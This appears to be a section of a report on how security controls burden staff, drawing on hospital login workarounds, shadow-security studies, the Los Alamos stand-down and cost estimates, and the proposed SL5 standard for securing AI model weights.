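Some workarounds caused harm. A hospital technician used a physician's PIN to create fake patient reports. Koppel had earlier documented physicians ordering medication for the wrong patient because someone had left another patient's record open on the computer. Session time-outs protect patients' safety as well as their privacy, although clinicians tended to see them as an annoyance.

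Koppel and colleagues describe workarounds as the norm in hospitals but do not give a rate. They did not choose hospitals or staff at random, and they probably heard about striking cases more easily than dull ones. The study is strong evidence that workarounds exist in many places and that supervisors often teach them as correct, but it can't show what share of logins involve workarounds.

### What one physician lost to logging in

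One clinic's dictation system logged users out after five minutes, and logging back in took a minute. A physician there estimated that he spent almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day logging in, or nearly 11% of the day. That would mean about 90 logins, or one every nine minutes, which is consistent with the five-minute timeout. Nobody timed him, though, and irritation may have led him to overestimate.

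If a badge or fingerprint cut each login to 10 seconds, 90 logins would take 15 minutes, saving the physician roughly 75 minutes per shift. He would also have much less reason to leave a session open. Lengthening the time-out would save time too, but it would leave records exposed for longer after he walked away.

Faster equipment doesn't help staff if it can't recognise them. At a large city hospital, death certificates required a doctor's digital thumbprint, but the reader could recognise only one doctor's thumbs, so that doctor signed every certificate, whoever had treated the patient. The signature no longer showed which doctor was responsible.

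Blythe, Kothari and colleagues (2018) argue in *Usable Security vs. Workflow Realities* that how usable a control is often depends on the setting, so one rule for everyone can be burdensome without addressing the main risks. A five-minute time-out may hardly affect a clerk who types all day at one desk, while a doctor who moves between rooms encounters it dozens of times.

### An exception log too long to read

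Norwegian hospitals let clinicians open a record outside their normal permissions if they give a reason, which the system logs. This resembles break-glass access, and its safety depends on someone reading the log. Røstad and Edsberg (2006) studied the access logs of a hospital record system and concluded that staff used this option too often and too widely for it to count as an exception. They also concluded that auditing the log for misuse was infeasible, because it was huge and many of the reasons in it were uninformative or came from a predefined list.

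In the Norwegian health sector, *Fact sheet 14 Access control* requires staff who grant themselves access out of necessity to document the justification. The organisation must then follow up each incident as a nonconformity, meaning a departure from the normal rules. This assumes that hospitals can follow up every incident, which is possible for a handful a week but not for thousands.

A long log is a poor tool for catching abuse because it takes too long to read and honest entries far outnumber dishonest ones. The table is based on invented figures. In it, 10 exceptions a month are snooping, reading an entry takes 2 minutes, and an automatic check flags 95% of the snooping and, by mistake, 1% of the honest entries.

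| Exceptions a month | Hours to read them all | Entries flagged | Share of flagged entries that are snooping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3,333 | 1,009 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 333 | 109 | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 33 | 19 | 49% |

Reading the longest log in full would take about 21 full-time staff. Reading a random 3% of it would take 100 hours and uncover a snooper in about one month out of four. The automatic check does better, but its 1% error rate is optimistic. If the snooper picks the same reason from the list as everyone else, her entry may contain little that identifies her as a snooper.

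*Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a thesis from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, reached a similar conclusion by simulation. At a large hospital with role-based access, where permissions depend on a person's job, auditing every exception was infeasible, and checking even a few percent was a very large task. The thesis predicted that decision-based access, which lets staff open a patient's record based on a decision about that patient's care, would bring some improvement and save health workers considerable time spent unblocking records.

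By 2014 many Norwegian hospitals had adopted decision-based access. Hystad questioned a panel of users and a panel of system administrators in several rounds and extracted reports from the record database at one hospital trust. He found that access still did not fit well enough with how staff treated patients. Staff often needed exceptions to keep patients safe, and the logs were long and nobody followed them up systematically. The evidence comes from one trust, but it suggests that a better way of assigning permissions does not by itself end routine exceptions.

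Røstad and Edsberg could also use the exception log, where staff had given informative reasons, as a starting point for working out what access people needed in their normal work. If the reasons show that a specialist is repeatedly consulted about patients on another ward, the hospital can give her normal access to those records, which would shorten the log.

### The compliance budget

In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) gave a general account of when people stop following security rules. They interviewed 17 employees of two large commercial organisations about why they did or didn't comply. Whether employees complied depended on the burdens and benefits compliance had for them, and on those they thought it had for the organisation. The researchers concluded that companies should manage people's willingness to comply like a financial budget, since security measures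 draw on it and it can run out.

In symbols, an employee complies with all her security tasks as long as

*c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B*

where each *c* is the effort one task seems to her to require and *B* is the total she will tolerate. *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides on the idea, adds that the effort people perceive matters more than the effort a company could measure, and that it accumulates across tasks.

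Suppose a researcher tolerates 30 minutes of security work a day. Logins take 10 minutes and access requests take 15. If the lab adds a 10-minute check on exported files, the total rises to 35 minutes and she starts to skip something. She will probably drop whichever task is most irritating or easiest to avoid, which may be the one that protects the model weights. The lab could prevent this by halving login time, without weakening the new check.

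Seventeen interviews can show that people reason in this way, but they can't measure the size of the budget or prove that there is a single one. Employees might instead judge each rule separately, asking whether this request is worth the trouble today. Adding a new control should reduce compliance with older, unchanged controls if people draw on a single budget, but not if they judge each rule separately. A lab could test this by giving the new control to half its teams first and counting how often staff in each half evade an older one.

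*Productive Security* (Beautement, Becker and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for studying such behaviour on a larger scale, using surveys that put employees in realistic scenarios drawn from interviews. Researchers at University College London had earlier combined interviews with a survey of this type, and their results show what people do while they wait for permission.

### Waiting for permission in an energy company

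*"Comply or Die" Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) drew on 126 interviews with American and British staff of a major energy company and a survey that 1,256 people completed. In one survey scenario, a group with a deadline had to share a large set of files that some members lacked permission to open, and setting up access took about a week. The most popular choice, at 32.6%, was to email the restricted files to everyone on the group's mailing list. The people who chose it rated it the second riskiest option, at 4 out of 5 for severity. They knew they were breaking a rule that mattered, so training on the risks would probably not have changed their answer.

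The survey asked people to rank four courses of action, none of which complied with policy, so nobody could choose to wait a week. The 32.6% figure therefore reflects which workaround people prefer once they have decided to use one, not the rate at which employees would break the rules.

In *Learning from “Shadow Security”*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) analysed 118 interviews, apparently from the same round, and counted how many people described each problem. They use “shadow security” to mean the substitutes staff invent when they care about security but think they can't follow the official rules.

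| What employees described | People (of 118) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Security blocked their main task | 53 | 45% |
| Security slowed their work | 47 | 40% |
| They used a method outside the rules after a block | 43 | 36% |
| They devised their own solution because IT support was slow | 38 | 32% |
| They wrote down passwords they seldom used | 37 | 31% |
| Staff used a colleague's account while waiting for access | 13 | 11% |
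| They kept local copies of files because the remote connection was poor | 12 | 10% |

One employee described a new team member who used other people's logins for about four months and got his own access to the systems only when he was about to leave. Another said the first trick a colleague taught him was to have outsiders rename a file's type so that it would pass the company's filter. But 108 of the 118 respondents said they took active steps to protect the information they handled.

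The numbers depend heavily on how the researchers counted. The 2013 paper reports that half of employees shared their passwords when a colleague lacked permission and a change would take too long. The 2014 paper reports that only 13 people mentioned borrowing accounts because access was slow. The percentages come from volunteers who answered a company newsletter, and the head of information security had encouraged them to take part. People who disliked the rules may have been more willing to talk, while others may have hidden worse behaviour despite a promise of anonymity.

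Managers often tolerated workarounds. Some told the researchers that new project members normally used somebody else's login until their own was ready. Threatening strict penalties doesn't solve this if nobody can enforce them. One of the researchers had studied another company that made any breach of its main security rules grounds for instant dismissal, a policy that would have required it to dismiss half its workforce every month.

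### How a workaround keeps the cost and loses the protection

When getting permission takes a week, staff can borrow a colleague's login in two minutes, and the colleague is doing them a favour. But the log then records the wrong person, the approver never sees the request, and the access doesn't end when the project does. Nineteen of the 118 employees worried about poor housekeeping of this kind. One knew of five or six people who had left the business or moved within it and still had the password.

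The invented lab that loses 450 hours a week to 600 access requests might think its controls are taking up less time if researchers start borrowing logins. Suppose they avoid 180 of the requests this way, at 2 minutes each. The access system then records 420 requests, and the lab calculates a loss of 315 hours, 30% less than before. The actual loss is 321 hours, still over 70% of the original. Nobody reviews the 180 uses of a borrowed login, and the system records them under the wrong person's name.

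The protection can fall by much more than 30%, because an intruder looks for the easiest way in. One password on a shared note can be enough to defeat a control that everyone else obeys. The remaining researchers keep filing requests, but this doesn't protect the lab from the shared password.

*How Users Bypass Access Control* (Bartsch and Sasse, 2012), a study of 118 people's experience of permissions at a multinational company, reports that the people who make security decisions often don't see problems with access control. In the shadow-security interviews, 8 employees said that the concerns they had reported seemed to go unnoticed. A lack of complaints can therefore mean that people have given up complaining and found a workaround.

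### Engineers and data scientists

There is less evidence on people who write software for a living. The shadow-security interviews covered IT and network maintenance staff as well as marketing and finance, but Kirlappos and colleagues did not report how many people they interviewed in each job. One employee carried two company laptops, an ordinary locked one and an unlocked one on which he could install software for technical work. The researchers warned that someone who tired of this clumsy arrangement might do everything on the laptop with broader access.

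Technology companies have admitted similar behaviour among their staff, such as OpenAI's researchers asking for overly broad roles and Google's employees accumulating network exceptions. These admissions are credible because they reveal a weakness, but they don't show how common the behaviour is. OpenAI's staff also modified internal tools, so engineers can change a control as well as avoid it.

The table shows how the documented workarounds might appear in a machine learning lab. The middle column is inferred from how such labs work, not from any lab's findings.

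| Documented behaviour | Likely form in a lab | What the lab loses |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use a colleague's login | A team shares one account or access key for the cluster | A reliable record of who opened a checkpoint |
| Staff copy files to a laptop because the network is slow | A data scientist keeps a dataset on her own machine | Control over the copy, and the ability to delete it |
| Staff keep passwords on paper | An engineer pastes a key into a script or notebook | Secrecy of the key wherever the file is copied |
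| Staff use exceptions for routine work | A researcher requests a broad role and renews it every time | Narrow permissions and a log short enough to read |

Copies on personal machines are especially a problem in data science, because analysts often need a whole dataset at once and a slow connection interrupts every step. A lab can make copying less tempting by putting fast computing next to the protected data, so that the approved place to work is also the fastest.

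### Where hospitals differ from labs

A researcher who waits for permission may lose an afternoon, but the delay is unlikely to harm anyone's health. Clinicians can justify more evasion, so the hospital evidence probably overstates how readily lab staff would break a rule in an emergency. Lab staff may also work around controls when there is no emergency. The energy company's employees in the survey had only a deadline to meet, and they still preferred to email restricted files. Their situation is much closer to that of a researcher with a conference submission or a model release.

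Engineers also have more technical skill than nurses. A junior doctor has to stand by the keyboards and press the space bar, but an engineer can write a short program that keeps her session open or renews her access whenever it expires. If she spends an hour writing it and then shares it, a hundred colleagues can use it with almost no extra work. The program is also harder to notice than a cup on a sensor. But engineers can also fix a bad control, while clinicians usually can't fix the software they buy. A lab that finds such a program can ask its author to help build an approved version.

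A snooping clinician usually reads one patient's record at a time, which does real but limited harm, whereas a single theft of weights can expose a lab's whole model. Hospitals have good reason to grant access when in doubt and check afterwards, because refusing it can kill someone. A lab can do the same for experiment logs and most of its code, where granting access by mistake does little damage. For weights, it has to refuse access when in doubt, so approval needs to be quick enough that researchers don't look for a way around it.

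## Security and science at Los Alamos

When in doubt, hospitals usually grant access, but a nuclear weapons laboratory usually refuses it because a leaked design cannot be taken back. Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico has worked under such rules since 1943, when the US government set it up to design the atomic bomb. It is one of the few research laboratories where auditors have tried to estimate the cost of a security failure.

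### The fence and the colloquium

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, and wanted each group to know only its own part of the work. Seidel, in *Here's your damned organization chart*, writes that scientists at Columbia, Chicago and Berkeley did not know what the other universities were doing. Workers at the plants that made uranium and plutonium did not know what the material was for.

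In his 1946 official history, quoted in the laboratory's magazine, Los Alamos Science (1983), the administrator David Hawkins judged that scattering the research among separate organisations and places had seriously hampered even the early work on the bomb's nuclear specifications. This is an insider's opinion, and it doesn't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of distance.

Groves wanted to divide up knowledge inside the new laboratory too. The director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had chosen Edward Condon as his deputy, but Condon thought that the security rules would prevent effective contact with the project's other sites. He resigned on 26 April 1943, telling Oppenheimer that compartmentalization meant doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". Oppenheimer never managed to replace him and had to rely on scientists with little administrative experience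 and administrators with no scientific background.

In May, at the physicist Hans Bethe's suggestion, the laboratory started a weekly colloquium where staff discussed the technical work. Groves called it a major security hazard. Oppenheimer replied that people who understood the project would also understand why they had to keep it secret, and that the meetings raised morale. Under their compromise, according to a history from OSTI, the Energy Department's publications office, scientists could attend but technicians could not. Groves also forbade discussion of production schedules and other sites' engineering details, although Los Alamos needed this information.

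Los Alamos had a closed perimeter with fairly free exchange inside it. A fence nine and a half feet high, with barbed wire on top and alarms, surrounded the technical area, and the library kept a list of everyone who had seen secret documents. Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* describes a memo in which Oppenheimer looked for a middle ground between Groves's policy and the total exchange that most of the scientists wanted.

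Despite this arrangement, at least three people at Los Alamos passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a theoretical physicist, supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall was a young physicist. David Greenglass was an army machinist, and the compromise kept employees like him out of the colloquium. Guards and fences couldn't stop any of them, because all three had permission to be there.

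Stricter compartments would probably have reduced what Fuchs learned, but they would not have protected the most valuable secret, since his own job was to work on the implosion that sets off the plutonium bomb. Before moving to Los Alamos, he had also passed on information about uranium enrichment while working in New York, where Groves's rules were in force. Other kinds of leaks were common throughout the project. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) takes its figure, which counts investigations, from the project's official history.

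Los Alamos tested a bomb in July 1945, a little over two years after it opened. Oppenheimer's openness may well have helped, but no second laboratory attempted the same task under Groves's rules, so nobody can say how many months his openness saved.

### The Hamre commission

The Manhattan Project became the model for secret government programmes during the Cold War, and the weapons laboratories added rules for decades. The rules next tightened significantly after allegations of Chinese espionage. In May 1999, a congressional committee under Christopher Cox reported that security at the Energy Department, which owns the laboratories, was completely inadequate, according to the Arms Control Association's *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*.

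The main suspect was Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos physicist. The laboratory fired him, and he spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, but prosecutors never charged him with passing secrets to another country. He had copied weapons codes onto portable tapes, and in 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling classified information.

The Energy Department asked a commission of 19 people from science, defence, intelligence, law enforcement and universities to examine the effect of its security measures. John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defence, chaired it. According to the American Physical Society, the commission studied all the department's laboratories because many of the newer measures deeply affected places that did no classified work.

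In *Science and Security in the 21st Century* (2002), the Commission on Science and Security concluded that the department's policies risked undermining both its security and its science. Relations between scientists and security staff were badly damaged. The scientists the commission met agreed that protecting secrets was important, and the security officers it met agreed that scientists should keep talking to outside colleagues, but the two groups disagreed about which information needed protection and how much.

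The commission also found that the department set its security spending without any rationale and ignored how the measures hindered science. The department spent almost nothing on replacing a labour-intensive paper system that burdened scientists and managers with unnecessary administration.

UPI (2002) reported the commission's warning that the emphasis on security was endangering scientific creativity. The commission criticised the department for ignoring the harm to science but did not estimate that harm itself. Its executive summary gives no figures for lost hours, cancelled projects, departures or recruitment, though its call to "restore a climate of trust" suggests poor morale. The warning therefore rests on the commissioners' judgment, which is fairly strong evidence because they included a former director of the CIA and a former defence secretary, who had no obvious reason to play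 down the need for security.

Its main recommendation was to base security on risk. Managers would weigh the additional protection each measure gives against what it takes away from research. Suppose that two rules each use up 1,000 hours of scientists' time a year. One protects weapon designs, and the other screens foreign visitors to a laboratory that publishes all its results. A manager who compared the protection they give would drop or simplify the visitor screening.

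The commission's other proposals included:

- making each laboratory's director responsible for both science and security;
- bringing laboratory staff into a council that would develop security policy;
- using polygraph (lie detector) tests mainly in investigations, and sparingly for screening staff;
- allowing reasoned judgment under the department's zero-tolerance policy;
- ending the use of vague labels for sensitive but unclassified information;
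- investing in biometric logins and other technology to make access checks both stronger and less intrusive.

The department said it had begun to implement 39 of the 45 recommendations, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). That is weak evidence that scientists' work became easier, and two years later the department had a much larger problem.

### Two disks that never existed

On 7 July 2004 Los Alamos reported that two classified computer disks were missing. A week later a laser partially blinded a student who was not wearing the required eye protection. On 16 July the laboratory's director, Peter Nanos, suspended almost all work, citing a pattern of safety and security incidents over the previous year, including two electrical near misses that could have killed workers.

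Managers then sorted the laboratory's 384 activities by risk. The 341 low-risk activities, such as office work and unclassified computing, had all resumed by 18 August. The 25 moderate-risk activities had all resumed by mid-December. The 18 most hazardous, which included work with nuclear materials and with classified disks, resumed slowly, and the stand-down officially ended on 27 May 2005, after more than ten months. The Los Angeles Times' *UC May Have to Chip In for Lab Closure* dates the full reopening to late January 2005, when the last store for classified disks reopened.

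Investigators found that the disks, which thousands of staff had been searching for, had never existed. Somebody had created inventory numbers for them, and employees later falsified the records to cover up the error. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*, the mystery might have ended quickly if two of those employees had not signed an inventory sheet without taking an inventory. The laboratory fired both.

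Laboratory officials blamed a long-standing attitude among staff that the safety precautions were too cumbersome and not really necessary, rather than a shortage of rules or ignorance of them. An internal task force had reported in 2001 that employees saw excessive safety, security and environmental requirements as an obstacle to their science. This fits the idea of a compliance budget, since people who already feel overloaded are more likely to sign a sheet without counting. The same accounts could equally describe carelessness, and nobody collected evidence that would distinguish the two.

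### Why one stand-down had two prices

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, compared two estimates of the stand-down's cost in *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005). The laboratory estimated $121 million, while the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that oversees nuclear weapons work, estimated $370 million. Los Alamos spent about $2 billion a year, so the estimates equal about 6% and 18.5% of its annual spending.

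| Cost, in millions of dollars | Los Alamos | NNSA |
|---|---|---|
| Labour in research programmes | 74 | 196 |
| Support labour, such as personnel and administration | 23 | Included in the next row |
| Support costs charged to the research programmes | 0 | 154 |
| Materials, subcontractors and other | 24 | 20 |
| Total | 121 | 370 |

GAO illustrated the difference between the laboratory's and the NNSA's methods with an imaginary unit whose staff cost $10,000 a day. The staff spend 40% of their time on low-risk work, 50% on moderate-risk work and 10% on high-risk work. Once the low-risk work resumes, the laboratory's method counts a loss of $6,000 a day. The NNSA's method counts the full $10,000 a day until the last high-risk task resumes, even if the other 90% of the work is back to normal.

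The NNSA used this method because the laboratory had not recorded how people spent their time, so nobody could verify which work had stopped. The NNSA called its figure an upper bound and acknowledged that it was too high. The laboratory's figure was too low because it left out support staff who had returned to work but were serving programmes that were still suspended. Including them would have raised the estimate to about $155 million. The laboratory's figure also left out the 15 members of the board that reviewed restarts, who spent four months or more on the process.

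Neither estimate covers the cost of fixing 3,047 less urgent problems that staff found during the reviews, or the later cost of delayed programmes. GAO concluded that nobody could calculate the true total.

Even an accurate total would not show how much security rules slow research, because the stand-down also covered safety and followed a breakdown of the controls rather than their normal use. Costs at the Energy Department's other sites are more specific to the disks. On 23 July 2004 the department ordered those sites to stop work involving the most sensitive classified disks until they had counted them. Almost all resumed within six weeks, and together they reported costs of $13.2 million, mainly for counting and destroying disks, writing procedures and training staff. Most of these figures were estimates, and some offices reported no costs because they regarded the work as part of their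 normal duties.

### The programmes that fell behind

The best evidence of lost output is the list of delayed programmes, because the weapons programmes had formal schedules with dates that outsiders could check.

| Programme | Effect of the stand-down | Position in late 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Refurbishing the W76 warhead | Final design review three months late | Production date of September 2007 kept |
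| Making plutonium cores for the W88 warhead | One key experiment at least six months late | 2007 deadlines kept, with less time to spare |
| Repairing an X-ray facility that photographs test implosions | Completion six months late | New date of March 2008 |
| Designing a plant to dispose of surplus plutonium | Trial up to 18 months late; $14 million in costs | Trial still delayed |
| Plutonium heaters for a NASA spacecraft | 23 planned instead of 36 | NASA used older spares |

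Some of these delays also had other causes, and the managers who told GAO that almost every programme had recovered by the end of September 2005 were judging their own work. To catch up, programmes dropped less important tests, gave scientists less time to analyse results and used up the spare time in their schedules. Staff who simulated weapons on computers consistently worked overtime. Test results had raised no concerns by then, but the programmes had less room to deal with a surprise.

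A few delays came directly from lost access to information. The Pantex plant in Texas, which assembles and dismantles warheads, finished safety analyses for two weapons late, one by about three months and the other by about six, mainly because it couldn't get data that Los Alamos kept on disks. The Air Force could not discuss a recalled satellite part with the laboratory's engineers. Los Alamos's supercomputers kept running, and other laboratories used them, but its own scientists could not do classified computing until mid-September.

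The laboratory's unclassified research suffered least, because individual scientists managed many of the projects and had few critical deadlines. Fewer people may also have noticed its losses for the same reasons. One exception was a facility with very strong magnets, which lost at least 135 days of magnet use and had to fly visiting researchers home.

### From disks to a central network

After reports of missing disks in late 2003, Los Alamos had already started to reduce the number it had to track. It moved information onto secure networks and destroyed the disks, which cut the total from over 80,000 to about 35,000. During the stand-down, the laboratory cut the total to 20,000 and put the remaining disks in 20 central libraries, where security specialists counted them every day. From February 2005, the NNSA allowed weekly counts. The laboratory planned to expand its classified network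 so that it could keep fewer than 5,000 disks.

A smaller stock of disks takes less time to count and produces fewer false alarms. The table assumes that counting one disk takes 10 seconds and that one record in 10,000 refers to a disk that doesn't exist.

| Disks | Hours for one full count | Records of disks that don't exist |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 222 | 8 |
| 20,000 | 56 | 2 |
| 5,000 | 14 | 0.5 |

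On these assumptions, a daily count of 20,000 disks would occupy seven people full time. A weekly count would cut that work by four-fifths.

No published figures compare the time a scientist spent before and after the change, so it is unclear whether it made her day easier. She no longer had to guard and account for her own disks, but she had to fetch them from a library. If that took 10 minutes a day, she would lose about 2% of her working time. Storing data on the network would save her the trip if she had a terminal in a secure area and the network held the files she needed. The final stage should therefore have been easier than the libraries, and possibly easier than the original system.

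A central network also makes one account more useful to a thief. Counting the authorised disks doesn't prevent someone from making a new copy, as Lee did with his tapes. In 2006, after the disk reforms, a contract employee unlawfully removed classified information from the laboratory, according to GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008).

According to Lab Manager, a later National Academies committee found that safety and security at the weapons laboratories had improved enough that they no longer needed special attention. The committee recommended reducing the reporting and administrative burden on the laboratories' leaders, much as Hamre's commission had wanted to remove unproductive rules.

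### What an AI lab can borrow

Los Alamos has operated under strict controls for more than 80 years, partly because the federal government pays for them. The NNSA agreed to reimburse almost all the costs of the stand-down and disputed only $14.3 million. The government also investigates the backgrounds of people who work with classified information before it clears them, and the laboratory has no commercial competitor that could launch its product first. An AI company would pay for a ten-month stoppage itself while its rivals released new models. The long history of the controls is good evidence that scientists can do serious work under them, but it is little help in judging whether a company could afford them, which weakens any argument for running AI labs like weapons laboratories.

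The W76 programme could absorb a three-month delay because its production date was more than three years away when the stand-down began. An AI developer may have much less spare time, for example when a model is due for release in four months.

The wartime arrangement is easier to copy. A lab could guard its perimeter and let researchers inside talk freely, a looser policy than OpenAI's tent around its o1 model. This would protect model weights better than ideas, because AI researchers go home and can join a competitor, whereas the Los Alamos scientists lived on an isolated, guarded site. Free exchange was also especially valuable at Los Alamos because everyone was working on the same weapon. A company with several unrelated projects would lose less by separating them.

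Any AI lab that keeps a register of its checkpoints will have some false entries, just as Google found mismatched records in its laptop inventory. The lab should be able to find out quickly whether a missing copy ever existed. Storage software can log every new file, and this log is more reliable than a signed sheet as long as staff can't edit it.

Los Alamos sorted its activities by risk only after stopping them, as OpenAI did with its workloads in August 2026. A lab could sort its work before any shutdown and decide which jobs would continue under supervision. Los Alamos allowed some urgent work to go on, including a shipment of nuclear fuel to France. Its officials said stopping the shipment would have delayed a project by several years and added $1 billion to the project's cost. If they were right, this one exemption saved more than twice the higher estimate of the whole stand-down's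 cost.

GAO's main recommendation on costs was that the Energy Department have accounting codes ready so that staff can record lost time as it occurs. Los Alamos had argued that creating more than 4,000 new codes during the stand-down would distract people from restarting work. When the NNSA later asked staff to correct their time records for the previous few months, the laboratory estimated that this would take over 16,000 hours and cost $1.6 million, and the NNSA dropped the request. The recommendation would also suit AI companies, which have not published how many hours their security pauses took.

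## What the strictest proposed security would cost an AI lab

Los Alamos could tolerate strict controls partly because the government paid for them. SL5, the highest security level on RAND's scale, would put similar controls on companies that compete with one another. RAND defined the level in 2024 by the attackers it should withstand, and a non-profit, the SL5 Task Force, has since tried to turn that definition into a plan labs could build from. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the group's first draft, which is designed for an attack by about 1,000 experts with up to $1 billion and several years.

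About 100 engineers and security specialists from AI labs, government and data centre companies work with the Task Force. Senior security officers at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, though according to the acknowledgments, contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. The draft covers only measures that a lab must plan years ahead, and it has no estimate of the money or research time they would take.

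### A researcher's day under SL5

The draft puts model development on a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside that network, sealed sections called Weight Enclaves hold the most sensitive models and every program that accesses their weights. Staff reach the network only from "Red Zones", rooms that meet the construction standard for US intelligence facilities.

| Requirement | What changes for a researcher |
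|---|---|
| No outside connections | She can't search the web, download a software package or use an outside company's AI assistant at her desk |
| Only tested and signed code in an enclave | She can't edit a line next to the weights and run it again |
| A hardware cap on data leaving an enclave | She has to summarise her results inside the enclave before she takes them out |
| Secured rooms | She leaves her phone outside, passes through interlocking doors and can't make a video call |
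| Screening of outside data | She waits for checks before she can use a new public dataset |
| Vetting by sensitivity of the job | She fills in a long disclosure form, and the lab screens her again every 13 to 18 months |

The ban on interactive coding would slow interpretability researchers most, because each result determines what they try next. If a researcher makes 20 small changes to a program in a day, and testing and signing take 30 minutes per version, she would need ten hours of approvals. If she debugs 18 of the versions on a less sensitive model outside the enclave, approving the other two takes an hour, or an eighth of her day. How much time this saves depends on how well the substitute model reproduces the behaviour she is studying.

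The rule on rooms could also require many escorts. Only people in the highest of five vetting tiers may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else needs a top-tier colleague beside them continuously. Thiergart and colleagues don't set a ratio, but if one escort could watch ten people, the invented lab of 200 researchers would need 20 escorts whenever all of them were at work, and 200 if each person needed their own. The lab could instead clear all its researchers to the top tier, but that tier is meant for the few custodians of the weights.

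Vetting also affects life outside work. From the third tier up, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At the fourth tier they must also give notice of travel, and the fifth adds restrictions that continue after they leave the company. The draft allows provisional access with extra safeguards, so a new employee may not have to wait for all the checks.

Training one model across several sites may become impossible, because each enclave has to stay in one building and any transfer above the cap has to be made on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues give the speculative example of data centres exchanging updates on disks once a day, and list the problem among their open questions.

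### Designs that spare researchers

In *Security*, a conference talk given a year before the draft, Thiergart (2025) explained why labs couldn't simply copy government practice. She said that official clearances were too slow for the industry, that many technical staff were not US citizens and couldn't be replaced, and that few engineers would agree to move to a remote data centre. She also said that the extreme compartmentalization typical of US insider-threat programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs".

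The draft standard deals with several of these objections. Companies would do their own vetting, and an office in a city such as San Francisco could join the isolated network over encrypted links. The strictest software rules apply only inside the enclaves. Elsewhere on the network, researchers and AI models can run experimental code that has not passed full human review if it stays in a confined environment with few privileges. A model in an enclave could also send out a short experiment plan for a weaker model to carry out, and the plan would use very little of the data allowance.

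Some of these compromises may weaken the protection. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private vetting can be good enough against a state, or whether California and Illinois law would permit the monitoring they want. They also question how much assurance a company's own security chief would provide by certifying its secured rooms.

Inference, the work of answering customers' requests, may be easier to protect than research. In her talk, Thiergart asked whether inference could continue at SL5 at all. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for inference. RAND believes developers could build them today with proven technology. The design relies on strict partitions and on data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. It protects models after training, so it doesn't help a researcher who needs to edit and rerun her code.

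The Task Force wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to, rather than to adopt it immediately. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that hosted the group, gives three to six months. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo also makes the case for preparing early, and argues that having the option "does not, in and of itself, slow down AI progress".

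That is true for a researcher whose tools haven't changed yet, but less true for the engineers who have to build the option, because labs need them for other work. Anthropic postponed its prototype of isolated research in May 2026 for this reason. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would take tens of billions of dollars and wants the government to own them. The chips also take years, because manufacturers have to design in the security features before production starts.

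Labs can do some of the preparation cheaply. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a short post for labs' chief information security officers, recommends recording which websites employees use, with their consent, and then finding substitutes, such as a downloaded copy of Wikipedia. It also recommends giving engineers an early version of a secure route to the weights, collecting their complaints, and letting them return to the old route while the security team improves the new one. This applies Google's simulation approach to an isolated network, and it would give a lab its own figures on lost time before the rules became compulsory.

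The Task Force, now a separate organisation, intends to collect such figures. According to a MATS research fellowship listing, *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, the group is building mock SL5 data centres with leading labs, and its projects include benchmarking researchers' productivity on an isolated network. The group doesn't appear to have published results.

### Estimates of the slowdown

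The estimates are judgments rather than measurements, and most contain no number. In an online discussion of Anthropic's security policy, one participant expected SL5 to be a large burden on a lab, especially if introduced in a hurry. Another imagined that whenever a researcher wanted to do anything unusual with the weights, a randomly chosen colleague would inspect all her code and commands in detail, and that neither the office nor the data centre would have internet access. The same participant thought that better physical security would add little difficulty.

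As a rough estimate, if researchers spend a fifth of their time on work covered by the inspection rule, and each inspection takes half as long as the work itself, inspections would use 10% of all research hours, not counting waiting and interruptions. Choosing inspectors at random makes it harder for two dishonest colleagues to cooperate, but the inspector may know nothing about the project and need longer to read the code.

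*Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an essay on what researchers could and couldn't do under high security, describes losses that are harder to measure in hours. Researchers would have fewer colleagues to consult and see fewer results from other teams. A lab might also have to limit researchers' use of its newest models if it doesn't yet trust those models. According to the essay, this last loss would likely be small at first and become large once models do research as well as people do. The Task Force's draft assumes that the lab would let its own models run inside the isolated network, which would reduce this loss.

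The only round number in wide use is Aschenbrenner's illustrative 10%, which he did not derive from SL5's requirements.

An hour lost by researchers also doesn't slow AI progress by a full hour, because progress depends on computing power as well as on people. AI Lab Watch, a newsletter on AI companies' safety practices, guesses that AI systems which made a company's staff ten times faster would speed up its progress only about threefold. If the same relationship holds for small changes,

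*progress = productivity^0.48*

because 10^0.48 is about 3. A 10% loss of staff productivity would then slow progress by about 5%, and a 50% loss by about 28%. To slow progress by 10%, a control would have to cost staff about 20% of their productivity. The formula rests on one guess about very fast AI, so it is a weak guide to small slowdowns. It also leaves out controls that waste computing power directly, such as a ban on linking data centres.

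### DePue's argument and Aschenbrenner's

According to DePue, AI leaders put speed ahead of security. That makes sense for a company if its rivals won't slow down with it, if security slows it noticeably, and if losing ground to a competitor hurts it more than a theft by a foreign state. The last condition is quite plausible. The Indian Express notes that extra security could also complicate the stock market listings that OpenAI and Anthropic are planning.

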